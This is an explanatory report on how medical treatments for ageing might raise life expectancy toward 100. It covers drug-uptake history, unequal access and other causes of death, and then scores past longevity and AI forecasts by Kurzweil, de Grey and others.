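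An 80-year-old in the worked example has a 9.5% chance of reaching 100. Slowing ageing raises it to 18%, and the ten-year reset raises it to 42%. A 50-year-old has longer to benefit from slower ageing, so the two have almost the same effect. Slowing ageing raises the chance from 7% to 36%, and the reset raises it to 37%.

The next table shows period life expectancy for the whole example population, assuming no other medical progress. The starting value is 84.2 years. "Half" means half the people of each age take the treatment.

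| | First year | After 20 years | After 50 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing a quarter slower, everyone | 84.2 | 89.1 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| Ageing a quarter slower, half | 84.2 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 91.4 |
| Ten years younger, everyone | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Ten years younger, half | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 89.2 |

Slower ageing at first adds about a quarter of a year to life expectancy per calendar year, roughly the pace at which record life expectancy rose during its past linear trend. It takes about 43 years to overtake the reset.

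Neither treatment alone would raise average life expectancy to 100. Suppose ordinary progress also adds 0.1 years to life expectancy each year, about the recent pace in rich countries, and everyone starts treatment in 2040. The average would then pass 100 around 2087 with slower ageing and around 2099 with the reset. If only half the population were treated, the average would not reach 100 this century with either treatment. Whether people could repeat the reset matters more than almost anything else about it, because a second reset that worked as well as the first would take the average to about 104 as soon as everyone had had it.

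The reset adds ten years to the lives of those who have it, but treating half the population raises national life expectancy by only 3.8 years in the first year, because overall death rates fall by 32%. The gain grows later because untreated people die sooner, so treated people make up more of the older population. Even if a treatment prevented every death among those who took it, treating half the population would raise life expectancy to only about 91 in the first year. In the long run, if the untreated half still lived to 84.2 on average, the treated half would have to average about 116 for the country to average 100.

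Scott and colleagues compare the same two kinds of treatment in an economic model of the United States, calling slower ageing "Peter Pan" and a single reversal at 65 "Wolverine". If a treatment adds one year to life expectancy, the gain to a newborn is worth $178,700 if it slows ageing and $103,500 if it reverses ageing at 65. The value of the reversal rises faster with age. Older people would therefore have a stronger reason to want it, and changes in their death rates would also affect the national average soonest.

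### How quickly earlier drugs spread

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a useful comparison because many healthy people take them for decades. Doctors began prescribing them in 1987. *National Trends in Statin Use by Coronary Heart Disease Risk Category* (Ma, Sehgal and colleagues, 2005) found that American patients at high risk of heart disease were using a statin at 4% of their doctor visits in 1992 and 19% in 2002. *Prescription Cholesterol-lowering Medication Use in Adults Aged 40 and Over* (Gu, Paulose-Ram and colleagues, 2014) found that the share of all Americans aged 40 or over taking a statin rose from 18% in 2003–04 to 26% in 2011–12.

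Use was much higher among older people, who account for most deaths. By 2011–12, 17% of people aged 40 to 59 took a cholesterol drug, compared with 43% of those aged 60 to 74 and 48% of those aged 75 or over. If those shares of each age group received the ten-year reset about 25 years after launch, life expectancy in the worked example would be about 87.

Use of a drug may also stop growing long before everyone who could benefit is taking it. In *Trends in the prevalence of elevated cardiovascular risk*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied Americans with unhealthy levels of blood fats but no heart disease. The share on medication rose from 26% in 2001–04 to 37% in 2009–12, then levelled off.

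Blood-pressure drugs took longer still. Effective ones arrived in the late 1950s, and a trial completed in 1971 showed that they saved lives. But until another trial in 1991, doctors did not think it worthwhile to treat older people who had only high systolic pressure, the upper reading (Saklayen and Deshpande, 2016, *Timeline of History of Hypertension Treatment*). *Long-term and recent trends in hypertension awareness, treatment, and control* found that even in rich countries, fewer than a quarter of people with high blood pressure had it under control in the 1980s and early 1990s in most of the age and sex groups studied. WHO's *Uncontrolled high blood pressure puts over a billion people at risk* (2025) puts the worldwide figure for 2024 at just over one in five.

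A gerotherapeutic could spread faster than cholesterol drugs, whose effects people cannot feel. People would probably notice being ten years younger, and a single treatment would not depend on remembering a daily pill. Weight-loss drugs also have visible effects, and their use has grown quickly, though only a small share of the population takes them. InsuranceNewsNet's *Swiss Re study* reports that more than 4% of American adults took one for weight or diabetes in 2024, five times the share five years earlier.

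### What weight-loss drugs may do by 2045

The insurer Swiss Re has projected how much these drugs will reduce deaths over the next two decades. The first two columns of figures come from Swiss Re's *The future of metabolic health and weight loss drugs*. The last converts the American figure into life expectancy, using the worked example.

| Scenario | Fewer deaths by 2045, US | Fewer deaths by 2045, UK | Rough gain in US life expectancy |
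|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 6.4% | 5.1% | 8 months |
| Baseline | 4% | 3.2% | 5 months |
| Pessimistic | 2.3% | 1.8% | 3 months |

These are totals for the whole period, so the effect in 2045 could be larger. If the effect grew steadily from zero, it would be about twice as large by then, or nearly a year and a half of life expectancy in the optimistic case.

These figures are far below the 19% fall in deaths in semaglutide's main trial because they cover the whole population, not only patients like those in the trial. Even the baseline scenario assumes that most overweight and obese people take the drugs. Swiss Re also warns that many people stop taking the drugs and regain the weight.

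*Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease in Germany* reports that treating 23% of the population with statins adds 1.29 years to the lives of those treated but only 0.30 years to the national average.

Starting late reduces the benefit as well. *Distribution of lifespan gain from primary prevention intervention* models preventive treatment for heart disease. Men in the model gain 12 months on average if they start at 50 and 6 months if they start at 80. About one man in nine gets all of that benefit, and the rest gain nothing. A gerotherapeutic should spread its benefits more evenly, because everyone ages.

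The British pension consultants Boyes, Caine and Fisher make a similar estimate for AI in *AI and pensions affecting life expectancy*. They note that, in the latest British projections, a 65-year-old's remaining life expectancy rises from about 23 years to about 30 over the next century. If AI produced that whole gain in a decade, as Amodei suggests, 65-year-olds would live to about 95 on average. The consultants think a gain of a couple of years over the decade is more plausible, though they call their figures crude.

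### Who would get the treatment

Many of the AI panel's forecasters expect medical gains to go mostly to people with higher incomes, who already live much longer. Ehrenfreund (2015) reports estimates that an upper-income American woman aged 50 in 2010 would live to 92 on average and a lower-income one to 78. For men the figures were 89 and 76. A treatment that added ten years would take the upper-income women past 100 on average, and the lower-income women to 88 if they also received it. Otherwise the gap would grow from 14 years to 24.

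Insurance affects access even to cheap drugs. Gu and colleagues found that 23.9% of insured Americans aged 40 to 64 took a cholesterol drug, against 8.1% of the uninsured. Some of that difference may arise because uninsured people see doctors less often and never learn that their cholesterol is high.

The differences between countries are larger. *Achievement of Guideline-Recommended Targets for Secondary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* surveyed people in 38 low- and middle-income countries who already had heart disease or had had a stroke. Only 13.6% took a statin, and in the poorest countries 9.7% did. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel does not expect AI to close the wealth gap quickly. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects annual growth to rise by 2050 from about 2% to 5% in advanced economies, but only from 4.4% to about 6% in developing countries. Some panellists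 argued that AI and robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries, which would remove the usual route out of poverty.

Access could also widen as patents expire, and governments would have a strong interest in paying for treatment. Scott and colleagues value a slowdown in ageing that adds one year to American life expectancy at $37.6 trillion, counting future generations. A one-off treatment would also be easier to deliver in a poor country than a lifetime of pills, provided it didn't need a specialist hospital.

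### Deaths that a younger body would not prevent

Accidents lower life expectancy more when people live longer, because each accidental death takes away more years. If everyone in the worked example also faced a 0.05% chance of accidental death each year, life expectancy would fall by 1.8 years, from 84.2 to 82.4. In a population with a life expectancy of 100, the same risk would lower it by 2.5 years.

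American drug deaths have a comparable effect. They rose from 22.8 per 100,000 people in 2019 to 33.7 in 2022, then fell to 24.0 in 2024 (Mehta, Polizzi and colleagues, 2026, *The US life expectancy rebound*). If people of every age faced the 2024 risk, drug deaths would lower a life expectancy of 100 by about 1.2 years. Mehta and colleagues think the recent fall may not last, because it coincided with a fentanyl shortage and the reasons people use drugs have not changed.

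Infections could push a country's life expectancy back below 100. US life expectancy fell from 78.8 in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021, mostly because of COVID-19. A younger population would probably lose less, since the virus killed mainly old people.

Some countries also start with a much lower life expectancy. Ten extra years would raise the United States only to about 89, and its current trend may not add much. Abrams, Bramajo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into US life expectancy stagnation from birth cohort mortality dynamics*, found that Americans born after 1970 have been dying at higher rates than earlier generations did at the same ages, from heart disease, cancer and external causes such as accidents and overdoses. Death rates also worsened for nearly all adults from about 2010. Mehta, a co-author, told UTMB (2026) that medicine is saving more lives but "more people are getting sick".

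Mokdad (2024) forecasts a US life expectancy of only 80.4 years in 2050. Lower rates of obesity, smoking or drug use would each add about half a year, according to The Albany Herald's *US life expectancy forecasted to stall by 2050*. A treatment for ageing would raise life expectancy more than all three changes together, and should also reduce much of the extra heart disease and cancer. It would do little to prevent overdoses or help people who never see a doctor.

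The stall varies between US states. In 2020, women's life expectancy was 84.5 years in Hawaii and 75.6 in Mississippi, although doctors in both can prescribe the same drugs. *All-Cause Mortality and Life Expectancy by Birth Cohort Across US States* (Holford, McKay and colleagues, 2025), the source of those figures, also estimated that women in parts of the South had gained almost nothing from one generation to the next. *Life expectancy gains across US states between 1941 and 2000* (Pifarré i Arolas, Andrade Santacruz and Fletcher, 2026) could not reproduce that result with better data and found gains in every state. Still, the gaps between states have hardly narrowed since the 1960s.

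### Which "100" would come first

Healthy people over 100 would become common long before any country had a life expectancy of 100. If half the population had the ten-year reset, about 22% of people would reach 100 at the resulting death rates, up from 6.6%, but life expectancy would be only about 89. If 1% of people lived 30 years longer, life expectancy would rise by only 0.3 years.

Health at 100 would depend on the treatment. At 100, someone who had the reset would have the body of a 90-year-old, and many 90-year-olds are frail. Someone who had aged a quarter more slowly since 30 would have the body of an 82-year-old.

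If an effective treatment arrived, events would probably happen in roughly this order:

1. Regulators approve it for one disease. The first users are ill or well off, and national figures barely change.
2. The number of healthy people in their late nineties and beyond rises noticeably, first in rich countries. News reports treat this as proof that lives of 100 are normal.
3. Forecasts of cohort life expectancy, which allow for later progress, pass 100 for people who are still young. If everyone took the slowing drug and ordinary progress continued, people aged 45 at launch would live to about 100 on average and people aged 30 to about 107. Period life expectancy would take another 47 years to reach 100.
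4. Period life expectancy passes 100 for women in a small, rich and long-lived place. Hong Kong is a good candidate, since women there already average 88.7 and one reset for all of them would bring that close to 99.
5. A whole country, men included, averages 100. Japan or Switzerland would be likelier than the United States, which would need about 21 more years of life expectancy than it has now.

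## Why past forecasts of very long lives failed

Futurists were predicting average lifespans above 100 well before modern AI, and every checkable forecast whose date has passed was wrong. Why they failed matters more than how many failed, because some of the reasons apply to today's forecasts and others may not.

### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil is the easiest forecaster to check, because he has put dates on his predictions since the 1990s. In a 1999 book, he wrote that by 2019 the expected lifespan would have risen "to over one hundred". *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) gives the actual US figure as 78.9, about two years higher than when the book came out. Life expectancy was about 77 then, so Kurzweil was predicting a gain of 23 years in 20, which is faster than longevity escape velocity and would have had to start almost at once.

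Kurzweil was still giving the same date in January 2005, when meeting it would have taken more than 22 years of progress in 14 years. *Life Extension* (2005), a summary of his views by the radio programme Coast to Coast AM, reports that he also expected lifespans of around 120 by 2029. Meeting that forecast would now take a gain of about 40 years in three years.

In Hamilton's interview *Chasing Immortality* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that people would largely have "mastery over our biology" in 15 years, and the tools to maintain their bodies indefinitely in 20 to 25. The first deadline passed in 2020, when COVID-19 was lowering life expectancy across much of the world. *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* (Kurzweil, 2006) put radical life extension "only a couple of decades away", which means about now. Kurzweil also told the American Foundation for the Blind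 in 2004 that "very powerful" biotechnology for staying healthy would exist in ten years, but that forecast is too vague to score.

His dates for escape velocity have held up better, partly because none has arrived yet. In 2016 Business Insider quoted him as expecting it "around 2029". In 2024 he gave a range of 2029 to 2035. By July 2026 his date was about 2032, according to Gefen (2026), *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*.

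Kurzweil's predicted date has slipped by three years in the past ten. It was 13 years away in 2016 and is six years away now, unlike forecasts that always stay 20 years off. If it keeps slipping at the same rate, it will arrive in about 2035, and it will then be clear whether he was right.

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts on other subjects often failed too. Slashdot reported that 34 volunteers graded 105 of his statements about 2019 and judged 12% true and 52% false. Most of the rest fell in between.

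### A thousand-year life and a $300 bet

In 2004, Aubrey de Grey claimed that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. MIT Technology Review's *Do You Want to Live Forever* describes him as a computer scientist who taught himself biology and has never done a laboratory experiment in human biology. *Do you want to live to be 800?* (McCall, 2006) reported the claim again, as possible in theory.

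The claim that someone who was 60 in 2004 could live to 1,000 can't be confirmed before 2944, but it could fail much sooner. That person would be 82 today and would have to break the current age record in 2066. In the worked example, two thirds of people who were 60 in 2004 are still alive and 7% will reach 100, in 2044. Treatments that reverse ageing would therefore have to arrive within about two decades to help more than a few of them.

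De Grey has also made a version of the claim that is harder to disprove. According to Scientific American's *Radical Life-Extension Is Not around the Corner* (2016), he said that the first person to live 1,000 years is alive today. That person could be a newborn, so nobody can test the claim until well into the next century. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036, which people can check much sooner.

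In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone already alive would reach 150. Mainebiz reports that each put in $150, that the winner's descendants or a university will collect in 2150, and that the 150-year-old must be able to hold a competent conversation. They hoped the $300 would grow to about $500 million, which assumes a return of 10% a year for 150 years. At 7% it would be less than $8 million. Mccann's *Wanna Bet?* adds that Olshansky thought an age of 130 was possible.

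Austad has said that US life expectancy would have to be 103.4 in 2150 for one person to reach 150, which requires a gain of only about 0.19 years per year. Whether that would be enough depends on how life expectancy rises. In the worked example, practically nobody would reach 150 if death rates fell by the same percentage at every age until the average was 103.4. About one person in 1.4 million would if the same average came from ageing 31% more slowly from the age of 30.

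About four million Americans were born in 2000, so roughly three of them might live that long. But they turn 30 in 2030, and their ageing would have to start slowing then. If the slowdown started later, it would have to be much larger, or a treatment would also have to reverse earlier ageing.

The two men now disagree less than the bet suggests. Briefly's *Could humans live to 150?* quotes Olshansky as "very optimistic" that medicine will slow ageing, adding, "I think it will happen in our lifetime." Austad says scientists are very close to being able to slow it. They still disagree about how large the effect could be.

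### The score so far

The table also includes the bar-napkin prediction by the biologists Gordon Lithgow and Simon Melov.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lithgow and Melov, 1990s: mammals' lifespans at least double | About five years later | Failed. The best drug combination adds about a third in mice |
| Kurzweil, 1999: average lifespan over 100 | 2019 | Failed. The US average was 78.8 |
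| Kurzweil, 2005: large-scale mastery of biology | 2020 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2006: radical life extension | About 2026 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2005: indefinite maintenance of the body | 2025–2030 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005: lifespan of about 120 | 2029 | Not yet due, almost certain to fail |
| Kurzweil, 2026: escape velocity | About 2032 | Not yet due |
| De Grey, 2021: even chance of escape velocity | 2036 | Not yet due |
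| Austad, 2000: someone then alive reaches 150 | 2150 | Not yet due |
| De Grey, 2004: someone then aged 60 reaches 1,000 | 2944 | Not yet due, but could fail by about 2066 |

All four forecasts failed, but four is a small sample. One man made three of them using the same reasoning, so they are closer to one mistake made three times than to three separate tests. People also remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones.

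### What happened to the companies

Investors have lost money on the same hopes. The best-known case is Sirtris, founded in 2004 to develop drugs that act like resveratrol, a substance in red wine. Resveratrol had lengthened the lives of mice on a fatty diet, apparently by activating a protein called SIRT1. GlaxoSmithKline bought Sirtris in 2008 for $720 million.

The evidence weakened soon afterwards. Resveratrol did not lengthen the lives of mice on a normal diet. In 2010 researchers at Pfizer reported that Sirtris's compounds seemed to activate the protein only when the laboratory test used a fluorescent tag, though defenders of the compounds disputed this. The same year, GlaxoSmithKline stopped a cancer trial of a resveratrol drug after some patients developed kidney damage. It closed the Sirtris site in 2013. Scientific American now presents resveratrol as a warning to people excited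 about rapamycin.

Geron was founded in 1990 in the hope of keeping cells young. It worked on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the caps on the ends of chromosomes. In 1998 its scientists and their colleagues showed that human cells given the enzyme kept dividing long past their usual limit. But most cancers also switch on telomerase to keep dividing. Geron's first drug was approved in 2024. It blocks the enzyme and is used to treat a group of blood disorders.

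Calico's backers, by contrast, never promised a date. Google set up the company in 2013, and its co-founder Larry Page called it "a longer-term bet". According to Scientific American, Calico aims to extend the human lifespan by a century. In 2014 Calico and the drug company AbbVie agreed to invest up to $1.5 billion between them. In January 2025 one of their drugs failed to slow the nerve disease ALS in a trial. This was an ordinary failure in a disease that is very hard to treat, and it is weak evidence about ageing. Unity Biotechnology's senolytics failed in much the same way.

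The price paid for Sirtris, Calico's deal with AbbVie and the $430 million or more that Larry Ellison of Oracle gave to ageing research total about $2.65 billion, roughly the average cost of developing one drug. So optimists can fairly say that nobody has yet tried to treat ageing on a large scale.

### Why the forecasts were too early

Kurzweil's 1999 book noted that the average lifespan had almost doubled since the Industrial Revolution and forecast another jump. But much of the earlier gain came from preventing child deaths, and few of those were left by then.

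The clearest case of confusing life expectancy with the usual age at death is in Time's *An Interview With Ray Kurzweil* (2010), where Kurzweil said that life expectancy was 23 a thousand years ago and that it is natural to be "dead in your 20s". Deaths in childhood pulled that average down, so it does not mean that adults usually died in their 20s. Amodei's argument that a second doubling is "on trend" has the same weakness, which he acknowledges. De Grey's forecast does not have this weakness, because it relies on repairing the body rather than on a trend.

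**Mouse results** explain Sirtris and the napkin. In 2005 Kurzweil also cited mice that ate ravenously, stayed slim and lived 20% longer after scientists switched off the insulin receptor gene in their fat. He expected this to lead to a blockbuster drug, but none followed. The drugs that now keep people slim work mainly by reducing appetite.

Fox News reported that some researchers expected people to gain 20 to 30 years of life because drugs had made mice live 20% to 25% longer. Even if people gained the same percentage, an American life expectancy of 79 would rise by only 16 to 20 years.

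**Treating biology like computing** explains more of the failure than any other error. In 2005 and 2006, Kurzweil argued that biology had become an information technology whose power doubled every year. His evidence was the speed of reading DNA, since sequencing HIV had taken 15 years and sequencing the SARS virus had taken 31 days. The price of reading DNA did keep falling. Freethink's *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, an extract from his 2024 book, gives the cost of a human genome as about $50 million in 2003 and $399 in early 2023, a 125,000-fold fall, or a halving every 14 months.

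Over the same 20 years, US life expectancy rose by about one year. Kurzweil was nearly right about the machines but badly wrong about the medical advances he expected to follow. Each new sequencer reads DNA faster, but our understanding of which letters to change, and what else those changes will affect, does not improve at the same rate.

Some forecasters underestimated the obstacle that drug trials pose. A drug typically takes about 12 years to develop, so nearly every treatment that was going to give people mastery over biology by 2020 had to be in development by 2008. Kurzweil thought many already were. His "very promising" example was torcetrapib, a heart drug that turned out to increase deaths. He had added that he would not rely on any one drug and that there were thousands of others, but most drugs fail in trials, and all of them must go through the same slow process.

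Austad told an audience in Maine that the first trial of a longevity drug, metformin, would start soon, but the trial was still a proposal in 2025.

Critics say that bold claims about the singularity make money. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* notes that Singularity University, which Kurzweil founded with Peter Diamandis, charged $15,000 for nine days and $25,000 for ten weeks. Eric Verdin, who runs the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, complained in 2024 that talking about unattainable things "sells books". Ottsjo quotes the remark and strongly resents it.

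Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* questions whether Kurzweil still believes his forecasts, but says he seemed "all too sincere" when he debated its writer in 2008. He was taking 250 supplements a day in 2005, which also suggests sincerity. Money probably explains why such forecasts are so numerous and heavily publicized better than it explains why they are wrong. The money can also arrive before the claims are settled. Sirtris's shareholders received their $720 million two years before the main doubts about its compounds appeared, whereas neither side of Austad's bet can collect until 2150.

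Some forecasters hoped to benefit from the advances they predicted, which may have biased their forecasts. Kurzweil's father died of heart disease at 58. Kurzweil was 56 when he told the American Foundation for the Blind that baby boomers like him could stay healthy until the new medicine arrived. He would be 84 in 2032. In 1993 the MIT researcher Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who expected to copy their minds into computers tended to predict that this would become possible when they were about 70.

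A later check of 95 dated predictions about AI did not find this pattern. Austad's optimism doesn't fit it either, because his bet will be settled long after his death. Personal hope may have affected Kurzweil's dates, but it is the weakest of the six explanations.

### Sceptics have been wrong too

Pessimistic forecasts have also done poorly. Populations exceeded one proposed ceiling on life expectancy after another, usually within a few years. *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (Dong, Milholland and Vijg, 2016) proposed a limit of about 115 years on individual lifespans, and five groups of scientists published rebuttals within nine months, according to *Evidence for Human Lifespan Limit Contested* (Kwon, 2017).

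Forecasts of AI have also been far too cautious. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of them. The clearest example was a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI had solved hundreds by October 2026. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

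Company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18.

Other reviews are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very fast AI progress. They found that progress on its numerical forecasts was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to 75%.

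AI has progressed at about three quarters of the speed that some of its boldest forecasters predicted, while US life expectancy rose at about 9% of the speed Kurzweil predicted in 1999.

### Which record to trust

Both of these records apply to forecasts of lives of 100 or more, but to different steps. A forecast such as Amodei's needs AI to become very capable, then to find treatments, then to get them through trials and to most of the population. The record of AI is the better guide to the first step and probably to much of the laboratory work, while the record of medicine is the better guide to everything that has to happen in patients.

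According to Todd's review, AI capabilities arrived earlier than forecast, but he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists five AI predictions whose dates have passed, four of which were wrong. In one of the four, from 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to soon read scans better than they could. Reading scans turned out to be only part of the job. Five predictions are too few to give a meaningful success rate, and the one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal in a mathematics contest.

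If Todd's rule also held for medicine, company leaders' forecasts could take up to three times as long as predicted to come true. Amodei's 7 to 12 years, counted from 2024, would then end between 2031 and 2060. This range is generous to Amodei because the rule comes from short forecasts about software.

Optimists can reasonably reply that the AI tools now used to design drugs did not exist when Kurzweil and Sirtris made their mistakes. A drug begun with the tools of 2021 that took 12 years to develop would not reach patients until about 2033, so its absence today does not show that AI has failed. Optimists still have to show that AI shortens the steps that defeated the earlier forecasts, especially the years between a good result in mice and a good result in people. Solving more mathematics problems with AI would not show this, but a drug against ageing that lowered deaths in people, on a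 schedule its developers had announced in advance, would be far more persuasive.

Sceptics need to say which delays in medicine would remain however clever the researchers were, because the record of slow progress is not enough on its own. A similar record would have been a good argument in 2024 against AI solving important open problems in mathematics, and that argument failed within two years. Some delays in medicine clearly would remain, such as the years it takes for enough people in a trial to die. Others, such as slow recruitment of patients, come from how people organise trials and could change without any advance in biology.
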